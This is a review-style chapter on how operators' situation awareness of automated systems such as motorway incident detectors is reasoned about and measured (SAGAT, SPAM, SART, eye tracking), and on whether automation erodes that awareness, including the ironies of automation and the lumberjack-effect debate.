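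*Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (Wang and Pinto, 2023) includes Kalman filters among the mathematical languages that researchers use to model operators. This doesn't mean that operators do the calculation, even unconsciously. Rouse and Morris explain that researchers often assumed that people steering a machine by hand had a perfect internal model of it, and that people who only monitored it had an imperfect one. Infinitely many imperfect models are possible, so a formula that matches people's overall performance may assume the wrong imperfections.

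People can depart from the formula in each of its terms. Their predictions may be wrong, and Rouse and Morris cite four studies in which the models that researchers inferred from people's behaviour differed systematically from the real system. K may be too small, as when an operator who has decided that a lorry is part of a queue gives little weight to its hazard lights. K may also be too large, as when a person drops a sound judgement because a machine disagrees. And since people find it hard to run their models, a busy operator may make no prediction at all and rely entirely on the observation, which has the same effect as setting K to 1.

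### When most alerts are false

The formula works for quantities such as the length of a queue. Whether a car has stopped is a yes-or-no question, so the operator needs a probability instead. The numbers in the following example are invented.

Suppose a detector checks a road 100,000 times, and the base rate of stopped vehicles is 0.001, so a vehicle is stopped during 100 of the checks. The detector's hit rate is 0.9, so it raises 90 true alerts. Its false-alarm rate is 0.01, so it raises 999 false alerts on the other 99,900 checks. Only 90 of the 1,089 alerts, about 8%, are true. Stopped vehicles are so rare that even a 1% error rate on the other checks produces far more alerts than the stopped vehicles do.

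The operator can now use their task model. Suppose traffic upstream slows in 80% of cases where an alert is true and 5% where it is false.

| | True alerts | False alerts | Share that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All alerts** | 90 | 999 | 8% |
| **Traffic slows upstream** | 72 | 50 | 59% |
| **Traffic does not slow** | 18 | 949 | 2% |

If the traffic has slowed, the probability that the alert is true rises from about 8% to about 59%. If it hasn't, the probability falls to about 2%. Slowing is strong evidence because it is 16 times as common with true alerts as with false ones (0.80 ÷ 0.05).

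A probability of 2% doesn't mean the operator should dismiss the alert. An operator who dismissed every alert that came without slow traffic would avoid 949 pointless checks but miss 18 stopped vehicles. Whether that is acceptable depends on how long a check takes and how dangerous the road is.

How often a system's alerts are true matters as much as what the operator sees on the road. In the 2024 tests of the English system, about 94% of alerts were true. With the same invented figures for slowing, an alert there would still have about a 77% chance of being true if traffic upstream hadn't slowed. An operator who moved from one control room to the other would have to draw a different conclusion from the same view of the road.

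Wang and Pinto describe the lens model, a way to study how well people weigh such evidence. It dates from work by the psychologist Egon Brunswik in 1952. One equation relates the available cues to the actual situation, and another relates the same cues to the person's judgement. A researcher can compare the two equations to find out whether an operator gives slow traffic too much or too little weight.

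### Where the check fails

The check can lead an operator to reject correct alerts if the task model is wrong. At three in the morning there may be few cars behind a stopped one, so suppose traffic slows in only 10% of true cases instead of 80%. The absence of slow traffic then barely changes the probability that the alert is correct, which stays at about 8%. An operator who still applies the daytime figures will estimate it at 2%. The mistake is also hard to discover, because if the operator dismisses the alert and the car later drives away, nobody may learn that it was there.

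Agreement between the operator and the machine can be misleading too. A trainee who learns what breakdowns look like from the cases the detector reports will rarely see the breakdowns the detector misses, and may think they don't happen. A similar problem arises if the detector infers breakdowns from slow traffic and the operator then looks for slow traffic to confirm the alert. Almost every alert, true or false, will pass this test, so passing it hardly changes the probability that there is a breakdown. The operator needs evidence the detector didn't use, such as a camera image of the lane.

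Watching a machine may be a poor way to learn to supervise it. Rouse and Morris report a 1982 experiment by Kessel and Wickens in which some people trained by controlling a system by hand and others by monitoring automatic control. Those who had trained by hand were clearly better at monitoring afterwards, although they could no longer feel the control stick. Kessel and Wickens inferred that the two groups had formed different mental models. They didn't show that the people who watched had picked up the machine's mistakes, so the experiment supports only part of the worry about learning by watching.

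Some AI systems produce outputs that no operator can predict. Srivastava and colleagues note that a deep neural network has so many parameters that it is very hard to extract a straightforward explanation from it, and that errors in such black-box systems can be difficult or impossible to recognise. The operator can still check an output by predicting what the road should look like if the output is true. For example, if a network detects a stopped car from a pattern that nobody understands, the operator can look for the car on camera.

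The check fails when the output has no consequence that the operator can observe in time. Suppose an AI system recommends sending traffic along another route because this will save drivers an average of four minutes. The operator can't see the saving beforehand, and afterwards can see how long the journeys took but not how long they would have taken on the original route. If the system also uses data that the operator doesn't have, a disagreement may mean that the system is wrong or that it has detected something the operator can't see.

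In such a case the operator can only rely on how often similar recommendations have worked in similar conditions. A single operator can hardly collect that record during a shift. The road authority would have to compare journeys with and without the diversions and give operators the results.

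## How is situation awareness measured?

In the imaginary experiment with 40 operators, the experimenter paused the task to ask about the lorry, which is a simple version of a real technique. *Measuring Situation Awareness*, a review of 14 earlier reviews, lists 38 tools and sorts them into four groups: questions that have right answers, people's ratings of their own awareness, ratings by an observer, and recordings of signals from the body, such as eye movements.

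Observer ratings are common in hospitals, where a trained observer watches a team at work and scores its members on a fixed list of behaviours. This doesn't interrupt the work, but the observer sees only what people do. Nguyen, Lim and colleagues (2018), in *A Review of Situation Awareness Assessment Approaches in Aviation Environments*, doubt that observers can accurately rate what is going on in someone's head. They add that people may change their behaviour when they know they are being watched.

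### SAGAT: pausing the task

Endsley introduced the best-known freeze probe, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), in 1988. It normally needs a simulator because the experimenter has to pause the task. While the operator works through a scenario, the experimenter stops it at an unpredictable moment and blanks the displays. The operator answers questions about the situation, and the scenario then resumes from where it stopped. The experimenter marks the answers against the actual situation at the time of the pause.

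The questions have to come from an analysis of the job. De Zwart, Jansen and colleagues explain in *When is more actually better?* that one method, goal-directed task analysis, produces a long list of the information a person needs to make the job's decisions. The researcher picks questions that cover a broad part of the list, though many papers don't explain the choice. *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars* adds that each question should be clear and relevant, with answers that are easy to mark right or wrong.

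*Operators' cognitive performance under extreme hot-humid exposure and its physiological-psychological mechanism* (2024) gives an example from nuclear power. To test perception, the experimenters asked operators to write down the approximate pressure, temperature and flow, and the state of key switches and valves. To test comprehension, they asked the operators to judge the condition of equipment such as the reactor, identify the accident and locate the fault.

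A short test for a motorway operator could have one question for each of Endsley's levels. Suppose traffic on a three-lane stretch runs from junction 4 to junction 5:

- **Perception:** Which lane, if any, has a stopped vehicle in it?
- **Comprehension:** What is the main cause of the slow traffic: a stopped vehicle, roadworks or heavy demand?
- **Projection:** If nobody acts, will the queue reach back to junction 4 within five minutes?

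The experimenter knows the first two answers from writing the scenario, and can find the third by running a copy of the simulation forward for five minutes without any intervention.

The table shows the answers of an invented operator at four pauses. The correct answer follows each wrong one in brackets.

| Pause | Stopped vehicle | Cause | Queue reaches junction 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lane two ✓ | Stopped vehicle ✓ | No ✗ (yes) |
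| 2 | None ✓ | Heavy demand ✓ | Yes ✓ |
| 3 | Lane one ✓ | Heavy demand ✗ (stopped vehicle) | No ✗ (yes) |
| 4 | Lane three ✓ | Stopped vehicle ✓ | No ✗ (yes) |
| **Score** | **4 out of 4** | **3 out of 4** | **1 out of 4** |

The total of 8 out of 12, or 67%, does not show the most useful result, which is that this operator notices every stopped vehicle and usually understands its effect but underestimates how fast queues grow. A louder alert would not help this operator, but a queue forecast on the display might. Endsley recommends scoring each question, or at least each level, separately because a combined score is less likely to reveal a difference between two displays or two groups of people.

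Four pauses are too few to judge one person, however. Someone who guessed on the yes-or-no projection question would do this badly 31% of the time. In *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals*, Smith, Endsley and Clark (2025) used far more questions. They stopped each participant 12 times in 24 minutes and asked 18 questions at each pause, drawn at random from a bank of 91. (The Endsley here is Tristan Endsley, not Mica.)

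Scoring is harder when a question has several correct answers. Suppose the experimenter asks operators to mark every stopped vehicle on a map, and there are two. An operator who marks five places, including the correct two, has found 100% of the stopped vehicles, but only 40% of the marks are right. Saner (2009), who studied a military rescue exercise, warned that many scoring methods give inflated results because they don't count such errors.

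### Does SAGAT test memory, and does the pause do harm?

Critics often object that SAGAT tests memory. With the screens blank, operators can report only what they remember, and a good operator may not bother to remember something that is always on display. Endsley (2021), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness*, replied that the evidence doesn't show a link between SAGAT scores and working memory, the ability to hold things in mind for a short time. This counts against the claim that SAGAT rewards people with good memories. But it doesn't fully answer the objection, since even an operator with an excellent memory may look up the queue length on the map when needed instead of remembering it.

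Stopping the task might also change how people do it. According to *Measuring Situation Awareness*, 11 studies tested whether these stops worsened performance or workload, and none found that they did. Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020) object in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification* that this kind of count treats a statistically non-significant result as proof of no effect. Studies in this field are often small, so they can easily miss a modest effect.

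A pause for questions could alter awareness even if performance stays the same. Operators asked twice about queues may start watching for them. Experimenters can reduce this risk by varying the questions and mixing in irrelevant ones. In one driving study described by de Zwart and colleagues, for example, participants had to give the colour of a pedestrian's coat. Such answers should be left out of the safety analysis, though some studies did not separate them from the relevant ones.

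SAGAT is more a method for making tests than a single test, because every job needs its own questions. *Measuring situation awareness in health care providers* reviewed five studies of SAGAT's quality and could not combine their results because the questions were different. For the same reason, a score of 80% in one study can't be compared with 80% in another. There is also no score at which a driver or operator becomes safe. Researchers can usually say only that people knew more with one display than with another.

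### SPAM: asking while the work goes on

Francis Durso and his colleagues developed the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM) in the 1990s. The operator answers questions while the task keeps running and the displays stay on. The experimenter signals that a question is waiting, and the operator accepts it when convenient. The experimenter then asks it and records whether the answer is right and how long it took.

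Suppose the question is whether the queue at junction 4 or junction 7 is longer. One operator answers after 1.5 seconds, probably from memory. Another checks the map and answers after 4 seconds, and a third searches three screens and answers after 11 seconds. All three answers are correct, so only response time separates the operators. In SAGAT, the operator who checked the map might have answered incorrectly. In SPAM, operators get credit for knowing where to look, which is part of working in a control room. Because a quick wrong answer does not indicate awareness, researchers need to report accuracy alongside speed.

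The main objection to SPAM is that answering questions is extra work. *Measuring Situation Awareness* reports that SPAM harmed performance or increased workload in six of the 15 studies that measured these effects. Operators can reduce the harm by putting off a question, but if they answer only in quiet moments, the experimenter learns little about the busy ones, when awareness is most likely to suffer.

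Researchers can, however, use SPAM in real workplaces, where a freeze probe is usually impossible. They can also disguise the questions by having a colleague ask them. Control-room staff already question each other about what they have seen and done, as Harun and Todd did, so an occasional extra question may add little to their work.

Critics also point out that SPAM scores correlate with workload, which suggests that SPAM partly measures how busy people are. This evidence is weaker than it may seem, because if busy people know less about what is happening, a good measure of awareness should correlate with workload too. *Divergence in situation awareness and workload* (Endsley, Dixon and colleagues, 2024) found that awareness fell by about 20% as workload rose among people operating unmanned vehicles on an inspection task. To separate awareness from workload, a researcher could keep the amount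 of work constant, improve only the information on the display, and see whether SPAM scores improve.

### SART: asking people to rate themselves

The Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), which R. M. Taylor published in 1990, is much easier to use. After the task, operators rate how well they understood the situation (U), how much it demanded of their attention (D) and how much attention they had available to supply (S). The score is:

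**SA = U − (D − S)**

The formula reflects the idea that awareness falls when a situation demands more attention than a person can supply. With ratings from 1 to 7, an operator who gives U = 5, D = 6 and S = 4 scores 5 − (6 − 4) = 3. The lowest possible score is 1 − (7 − 1) = −5 and the highest is 7 − (1 − 7) = 13. A longer version of SART uses ten ratings and has a wider range, so interpreting a score requires knowing which version a study used. *Will You Be Aware?* (2025), a study of people wearing augmented-reality displays, reports average scores of 16.1 and 13.7, both above the short version's maximum.

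People can't rate their ignorance of something they never noticed. Suppose an operator misses a van that has stopped in lane three. The operator remembers a quiet morning and gives U = 6, D = 2 and S = 6, for a score of 10. A colleague who spots the van and spends ten busy minutes dealing with it gives U = 6, D = 6 and S = 6, for a lower score of 6.

The example also shows that higher demand lowers the score even when understanding stays the same. In *Human-Centered Design and Evaluation of a Workplace for the Remote Assistance* (2023), people remotely assisted automated vehicles while doing a separate memory task, and their SART scores fell when the memory task was hardest. They may have understood less about the vehicles, or may have been reporting only that they were busy.

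Endsley's 2020 meta-analysis compared self-ratings with two objective measures, SAGAT and SPAM. According to *Measuring Situation Awareness*, a few studies found moderate correlations between SART, a self-rating scale, and these measures, but most found no significant correlation. Endsley concluded that self-ratings reflect people's workload and their confidence in their awareness. One study in the review supports her conclusion. It used QUASA, which tests what people know and asks how confident they are, and found that people with higher SART scores were more confident but less accurate.

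*Will You Be Aware?* found slightly better agreement. Its researchers labelled awareness of an incident as good only if the participant answered questions at all three levels. Across 60 incidents, these labels correlated with SART at r = 0.26, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. The correlation leaves most of the variation unexplained, though the paper calls it moderate.

Still, confidence is worth measuring. Operators who wrongly think they know what is happening have little reason to check, so they may be more dangerous than operators who know they are lost. An experimenter can find them by asking for a confidence rating with each SAGAT answer. SART is also easy to administer, doesn't interrupt anything and can be used after a real shift. It is a reasonable way to learn how a new display feels to operators, but it gives poor evidence of what the display helps them know.

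### How well do the scores predict performance?

Endsley compared SAGAT and SPAM in a meta-analysis of 243 studies. One measure was sensitivity, the share of studies in which a method detected an expected difference in awareness, such as one between experts and novices. SAGAT's sensitivity was 85.5% across 152 studies, and 94% in the 64 studies that used it as she intended, with proper pauses, separate scores for levels or questions, and enough participants. SPAM's sensitivity was 64%.

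These figures favour SAGAT, but they come from its inventor. Bakdash and colleagues also point out that a study could count as a success if at least one of its results was significant. Scoring SAGAT by level or by question gives a study more results and therefore more chances to succeed, which may explain some of SAGAT's advantage.

Sensitivity also doesn't show whether people with better scores perform better. Endsley reported average correlations with performance of 0.459 for SAGAT and 0.411 for SPAM, excluding non-significant results, and judged the two methods equally predictive.

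Bakdash and colleagues re-examined the 46 papers behind the averages and found usable data in 38. Those 38 papers reported 241 correlations, of which only 117 were positive and statistically significant. The average of all 241 was 0.29, compared with an overall average of 0.46 in Endsley's filtered results, so the filter made the relation look 56% stronger.

The typical study had 24 participants, and with so few, a correlation has to be at least about 0.27 to pass Endsley's filter. The average of the correlations that pass must therefore be higher than 0.27, even if awareness is unrelated to performance. Studies can also test several correlations, which raises their chance of finding a significant one. If the true correlation is 0.29, a study of 24 people that tests one correlation has a 41% chance of a significant result. If it tests three, the chance that at least one is significant is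 1 − (1 − 0.41)³, or about 79%.

Bakdash and five co-authors (2021) then conducted a meta-analysis of 678 effects from 77 papers, found through a systematic search and covering ten measures of awareness. The average correlation between awareness and performance was 0.26, so awareness scores account for about 7% of the variation in performance (0.26² ≈ 0.07). Individual effects could plausibly lie between −0.15 and 0.60. A newer meta-analysis, *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), pooled 265 effect sizes from 87 studies, including many about what affects awareness, and describes the relation with performance as moderate.

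One explanation for the low average is that awareness matters less than theorists claim. Bakdash and co-authors suggest that the major theories may need revision and warn that improving awareness may not improve performance much. Endsley's theory does allow for a loose relation between awareness and performance, because in it good awareness only makes a good result more likely.

Another possible explanation is that the measurements are noisy. If both scores contain random error, the correlation a researcher observes will be smaller than the true one:

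**observed r = true r × √(reliability of awareness score × reliability of performance score)**

Reliability runs from 0, for pure noise, to 1, for no random error. If the true correlation were 0.5 and both measures had a reliability of 0.5, researchers would observe a correlation of only 0.25. Reliability this low is possible. In one study of nursing students, an index of how well SAGAT questions agreed with each other ranged from 0.37 to 0.72. But few researchers have measured the reliability of awareness scores, so nobody can say how much of the gap noise explains. Until researchers know, a road authority that tests a new display should measure both what operators know and how well they handle incidents.

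### Eye movements and other signals from the body

Researchers have tried to use physiological measures to assess situation awareness without interrupting the operator. The most common is eye tracking, which shows which display the operator looked at and for how long, so it is mainly useful for studying perception.

The strongest result in its favour comes from de Winter, Eisma, Cabrall and colleagues (2018), in *Situation awareness based on eye movements in relation to the task environment*. They had 86 people watch six dials for about ten minutes and press the space bar whenever a pointer crossed a threshold. Every 90 seconds the screen went blank and the participants wrote down the state of the dials. The researchers also recorded whether each person glanced at a dial while its pointer was crossing the threshold. These glances correlated with detection at r = 0.31 for single crossings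 and at r = 0.78 for people's overall scores. The freeze-probe answers were mostly poor and were only weakly related to detection.

The figures of 0.31 and 0.78 are compatible. On a single crossing, a person may glance at the dial and still fail to react, or may notice the movement in peripheral vision. Over ten minutes these cases tend to average out, and people who regularly look at the right dial detect more crossings. The 0.78 is therefore good evidence about who monitors well, but an observer who sees one glance still can't be confident that the person noticed that crossing.

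From these results, de Winter and colleagues conclude that eye movements measure awareness more effectively than SAGAT does. A task with six dials doesn't support so broad a conclusion. Looking at a dial as it crosses the threshold is almost the whole task, so looking would be expected to predict success. A traffic operator who glances at a stationary lorry has only begun the task. The participants also had no reason to remember where the pointers were once they had pressed the space bar.

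Stapel, El Hassnaoui and Happee (2020), in *Measuring Driver Perception*, found a much weaker connection on real roads between where drivers looked and what they were aware of. They had 13 drivers make 91 left turns at busy urban junctions in a car that tracked their eyes and the surrounding traffic. After each turn, the driver parked and picked out the road users they had just met from a set of pictures that included decoys. Drivers had looked almost directly at 72.8% of the road users who mattered for the turn, but recognised only 36.1% of them. Their gaze helped predict which road users were relevant, but not which ones they would recognise.

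Drivers also recognised 18% of the road users their gaze had never come within 10 degrees of, so people can notice things without looking straight at them. The test depends on memory, because drivers took it about a minute after leaving the junction, and some may have noticed a cyclist, given way and then forgotten. The results therefore don't prove that drivers failed to see half of what they looked at, but they show that it is risky for a machine to treat a glance as proof of awareness.

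Some researchers have tried to cover the higher levels by adding data on what people do. *Method for Inferential Continuous Assessment of Driver's Situational Awareness*, by Stojmenova Pečečnik, Kofol and Sodnik, uses gaze to assess perception and the smoothness of driving to assess comprehension and projection. For example, it counts braking harder than 2.02 metres per second squared as a sign of poor projection. But a driver may brake hard because of something nobody could have foreseen, such as a child running into the road. This approach also brings back the circularity that Flach warned about, because it infers awareness from performance.

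Other signals come from the heart, skin and brain. Smith and colleagues recorded six kinds of signal, including brain activity, heart rate and eye movements, from 31 people flying a simulated aircraft, and used them in a model to predict SAGAT-style scores. They tested the model with Q², which is 1 for perfect predictions of unseen data and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. Q² was 0.14 for perception, 0.00 for comprehension, 0.26 for projection and 0.36 for the total score. The model could therefore predict total scores somewhat better than guessing the average, but not comprehension scores.

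Xiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal EEG and Eye-Tracking Assessment of Perceived Mental Workload and Situation Awareness*, recorded brain activity and eye movements from 30 people during a screen-monitoring task. Several measures of rapid eye movements differed between people with higher and lower awareness, but the researchers grouped participants by their SART scores, so the signals may reflect confidence or workload instead of knowledge. They describe the signals as candidates that need further validation.

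Physiological measures in general are hard to interpret because they also change with workload. A faster heartbeat may mean that an operator has noticed a dangerous situation, or only that they are struggling with too many tasks. A supervisor in a control room cannot yet use any of these signals to determine whether a particular operator knows about a particular stopped car.

### Testing the internal task model

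An operator can get a perfect SAGAT score without understanding how the job works. Suppose a lorry is blocking lane one and the queue behind it is 600 metres long. One operator knows that a queue grows when vehicles arrive faster than they can get past the lorry. The other has noticed that queues on this road usually grow by 60 metres a minute, and believes they always do. On an ordinary weekday, both know which lane is blocked and how long the queue is, and both correctly expect it to reach 1,200 metres in ten minutes, so both score 100% at all three levels.

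On the evening of a football match, more vehicles arrive and the queue grows by 120 metres a minute. It reaches 1,200 metres in five minutes, but the second operator still expects it to take ten and sets the warning signs too late. On both days the operator had the current facts right but used a wrong internal task model, which happened to produce a correct prediction on the weekday.

A wrong answer to a SAGAT question can be hard to interpret. In the simulator that Smith and colleagues used, pumps moved fuel between tanks. Participants needed only to have noticed a pump's current state to say whether it was on, but they also had to know how the pumps affected each other to say whether the level in a tank was rising. A mistake on the second question could come from not having noticed a pump or from not understanding the system.

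Prediction questions separate these causes by giving people all the current facts. An experimenter might ask: "A lorry is blocking lane one. Vehicles are arriving exactly as fast as they can get past. How much longer will the queue be in ten minutes?" The first operator will say it won't be any longer, and the second will say 600 metres. Neither had to notice anything on a screen, so the difference must come from what they know about queues or how they reason about them. The question works because the two models lead to different predictions in this case, which they would not for an ordinary weekday.

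In a concept map, people draw the parts of the task and connect them with labelled arrows, such as "a blocked lane causes a queue". The result looks much like Moray's lattice. An experimenter can compare an operator's map with an expert's. If the expert drew ten links and the operator drew eight, of which six match, the operator has left out four links and added two. These omissions and additions may be more useful than an overall score, because a trainer can use them to decide what to teach. But experts can disagree about the correct map. People may also draw a link they learned from a manual and never use, or leave out something they do every day without thinking.

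The method closest to the operator's real job is to plant a fault in the simulated system and record what the operator checks and does. For example, the experimenter could recreate the wrong-location alert described earlier, in which the camera shows an empty lane while traffic brakes further back, and see whether the operator moves the camera or dismisses the alert.

That fault tests the operator's model of the automation. To test the task model, the experimenter could have the system locate the car correctly but recommend closing the wrong lane. In either case, an operator who misses the fault may not have looked. A freeze probe just after the operator responds helps to show what they had noticed. If the operator knew that traffic was braking behind an apparently empty lane but dismissed the alert anyway, they probably didn't know what that implied.

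The experimenter can't plant many faults in one session, because an operator who has found two will start looking for a third. The test would then measure how well people find faults they expect, whereas operators in a real control room might work for weeks without encountering a fault.

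## Does automation lower its supervisor's awareness?

Operators who go weeks without a fault may get worse at noticing one. People who have been watching automation instead of doing the task themselves are slower or less successful at detecting a failure and taking over, which researchers call the out-of-the-loop problem. The usual explanation is that watching has lowered their situation awareness. Automation does lower awareness in many experiments, but in others it makes no difference, and researchers still disagree about how far the laboratory results apply to trained staff in real control rooms.

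### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, made the classic case for expecting automation to lower its supervisor's awareness. Writing mainly about industrial plants, she began by observing that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave operators the rest, which is mostly monitoring the machine and taking over when it fails.

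The skill needed to take over from automation fades without use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while an inexperienced one makes it swing above and below the target. Someone who has only monitored for a long time may have become inexperienced again. If they take over and the process starts to swing, they can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or they have misjudged the controls.

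A supervisor's awareness also requires knowledge of how the process behaves. Bainbridge argued that people develop this knowledge only by using it and seeing the results, and recall it less easily the less they use it. Classroom teaching without practical exercises doesn't help much.

The operator also needs an up-to-date picture of the process, which takes time to build. Operators who ran plants by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what was happening. Someone who suddenly has to take over from a machine doesn't have that time. Something has probably gone wrong too, so they need to be more skilled and less busy than usual.

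Bainbridge cited studies of vigilance to argue that even highly motivated people can't keep watching a display for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. An alarm can replace this monitoring, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm has failed. Making operators write down the readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

Bainbridge's last premise is that companies install a computer because it makes better decisions than a person, and then ask a person to check those decisions. If the computer is faster and takes more into account, nobody can check its reasoning as it works. She called this an "impossible task". She concluded that automation gives operators a job that only someone still controlling the process could do. The most successful systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may therefore need the most spending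 on training.

Some of these premises don't apply to every job. A motorway operator can still check an alert on camera, so that task is far from impossible. The half-hour limit comes from tasks where very little happens, whereas operators in a city traffic centre handle radio calls and several incidents at once. The premise about skill is harder to dismiss. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on skills their operators had learned by running them manually, which later operators wouldn't have. A plant could seem safe for years and then become riskier as its staff retired, even if the equipment stayed the same.

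### Four ways to lose touch with the process

Bainbridge's argument contains several causes of lost awareness, and they need different remedies.

Operators pay less attention to a process that seldom fails. This is partly reasonable, because searching for faults takes time away from other incidents. It becomes over-reliance when operators accept the machine's output, or the absence of an alarm, with less checking than the machine's error rate warrants. In 2024, the detector on one stretch of English road found only 69% of stopped vehicles. An operator who checks the cameras often enough for a stretch where the detector finds nearly every stopped vehicle may check far too seldom on a stretch like that one.

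Whether automation lowers awareness depends largely on what people do with the attention they save. Drivers of automated cars who take up other tasks are less aware of the road than people driving manually. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, describe earlier findings on partly automated cars as mixed. In some studies drivers looked away from the road much more when the system was on, and findings on whether the system changes drivers' workload also conflict.

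Awareness may suffer even when people watch attentively, because watching doesn't require the same thinking as acting. An operator must work out what the lorry is blocking to decide whether to close a lane, but can skip that step when watching a machine close it. Memory research gives this idea some support, since people remember things better when they have produced them themselves.

In 1995, Endsley and Kiris automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that imitates a specialist's decisions. People kept different amounts of control, and then the expert system failed. Low awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure. When other researchers later ranked the study's conditions, awareness and post-failure performance both tended to fall as automation increased. The rank correlation was −0.84 for each, where −1 would mean a fall at every step.

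Endsley and Kiris concluded that the shift from active to passive processing was the most likely cause. Their inference is reasonable, but a person who makes more of the decisions also gets more practice and feedback. To isolate the effect of passivity, an experimenter could give two groups the same training and screens, have one group choose each route while the other watches a recording of those choices, and then use a freeze probe to test what both groups know.

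Automation can also "camouflage" a fault by correcting for it, as Bainbridge pointed out. Suppose a tank is leaking and an automatic valve lets in more water to keep the level steady. An operator watching the level sees nothing unusual until the valve is fully open and the level drops. Someone working the valve by hand would have noticed that they had to keep opening it further. For this reason, Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously.

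Supervisors can lack feedback about the automation itself as well as about the process it controls. In 1992 an Airbus A320 crashed on its approach to Strasbourg. In slides on automation, Endsley notes that the crew may have mistakenly entered a descent of 3,300 feet per minute instead of an angle of 3.3 degrees. Pilots could make that mistake while paying full attention if nothing they saw made clear which instruction the autopilot was following.

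An operator's attention can lapse within an hour, but loss of practice makes their internal task model go out of date over months. For example, if software sets the speed limits near a busy exit while the traffic there changes, the operator has no chance to learn that their old expectations are wrong. Better displays would do little to fix this. Bainbridge suggested a short period of hands-on control in each shift, or practice on a simulator where that was impossible.

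### The lumberjack effect

In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues looked for a pattern across 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. They counted a system as more automated if it took over more of a function, or if it went further along the sequence from acquiring information to carrying out a decision. They expected more automation to help people more while it worked and to harm them more when it broke down. They called this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree has further to fall.

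Few of the experiments reported how large their effects were, so the researchers ranked the conditions within each experiment. Two conditions got different ranks only if they differed significantly, and otherwise they tied. The researchers then calculated Kendall's tau, a correlation between rankings. It is +1 if a result rises with every step up in automation, −1 if it falls with every step, and 0 if there is no consistent trend. They averaged these figures across the experiments:

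| Result | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

All of these except the workload figure passed a one-sided test of significance. The averages support the lumberjack effect, but the results for awareness varied a lot between experiments. Awareness fell with more automation in five experiments, did not change in four and rose in two. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), which Endsley herself co-wrote, reported one of the last two. In that experiment, awareness and workload both tended to rise with the degree of automation.

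The awareness figure also combines scores from tests such as SAGAT with errors, such as following a machine's wrong advice, that the researchers counted as signs of low awareness. This is the circularity Flach warned about, and it means that the −0.29 partly measures performance. Tau also ignores the size of an effect. In an experiment with two conditions, a small loss and a large one both give −1 if they are statistically significant.

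The meta-analysis found the clearest trade-off when automation went from analysing the situation to choosing an action. On the motorway, for example, the system would go from alerting the operator that a car has stopped to recommending that lane two be closed. In the six experiments that included both kinds of automation, the average tau was +0.68 for performance while the automation worked and −0.90 after it broke down. The researchers advised designers to keep people at least partly involved in choosing and carrying out actions wherever a failed takeover would be serious. The advice is sensible, but the −0.90 is weak support for it because only two of the six experiments appear to have measured performance after a breakdown.

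### The dispute over nuclear control rooms

Most participants in these experiments were students. Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study nuclear control rooms, doubted that the results would apply to complex work. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), they tested the lumberjack effect with expert operators doing realistic tasks in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a plant's whole control room. They did not find the expected trade-off.

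Jamieson and Skraaning had been sceptical for some time. In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018), they listed a series of simulator studies going back to 1997 and called their path a "Road to Disillusionment". In a later response to the researcher David Kaber, they wrote that human factors models had been of little use in predicting performance in twenty years of realistic simulator studies.

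Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the simulation, the measures and the results limit what anyone can conclude from the experiment. As their title indicates, they accept that the degree of automation (DOA) made no difference in this case, but deny that this was a fair test of the theory.

That distinction can be legitimate. Under the lumberjack effect, people who gain more from automation while it works lose more when it fails. If the extra automation barely changed the operators' work in normal running, we should expect little loss when it fails, and finding none is weak evidence against the effect. But the same kind of reply can also protect a theory from any unwelcome result. The theory's defenders would have a stronger case if they said in advance which result from an experiment with real operators would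 count against it.

The disagreement may partly come from differences in participants' experience. An hour of watching can hardly erase a task model that an expert built over years, but it might stop a student who learned the task that morning from forming one. Onnasch and colleagues found no sign that experience changed the pattern, though only three of their experiments used experts. If Bainbridge was right that operators can rely on skills from earlier practice, good results with today's experts don't guarantee good results with successors who have always had the automation.

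Displays may also affect whether automation lowers awareness. If a realistic control room keeps showing pressures, temperatures and flows whatever the automation is doing, an operator can follow the process without controlling it. Simplified laboratory displays may offer less to follow. The meta-analysis found no effect of displays but reported having too few experiments to rule one out.

The experiments may also have tested different kinds of failure. The meta-analysis's figure for performance after a failure covered only cases where the automation stopped completely and people had to do the task by hand. Failures in real plants and aircraft can be much less clear. For example, an automatic procedure might follow its steps correctly but use a wrong reading, while everything else works. Skraaning and Jamieson later examined several airline accidents to show how complicated such failures are.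 A complete breakdown is easier to notice but leaves the operator with more to do, so an operator could cope well with one kind of failure and badly with the other.

Tao (2021) tested automated emergency procedures for nuclear plants and found that a high level of automation gave good performance and reduced operators' workload, but also reduced their awareness. This fits part of the lumberjack effect. It also shows that awareness can fall without visibly harming performance, which may be why realistic experiments that mainly measure performance find so little effect.

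### How long does awareness take to rebuild?

Some of the most precise answers come from research on automated cars, because a driver may have only seconds to take over. In an experiment described in Lu's doctoral thesis, *Human Factors of Transitions in Automated Driving* (Delft University of Technology, 2020), 34 people watched traffic clips lasting 1 to 20 seconds. After each clip, they rebuilt the scene on a screen by placing the other cars around their own and indicating the cars' relative speeds. Their awareness of the number of cars improved with longer clips and levelled off somewhere between 7 and 12 seconds.

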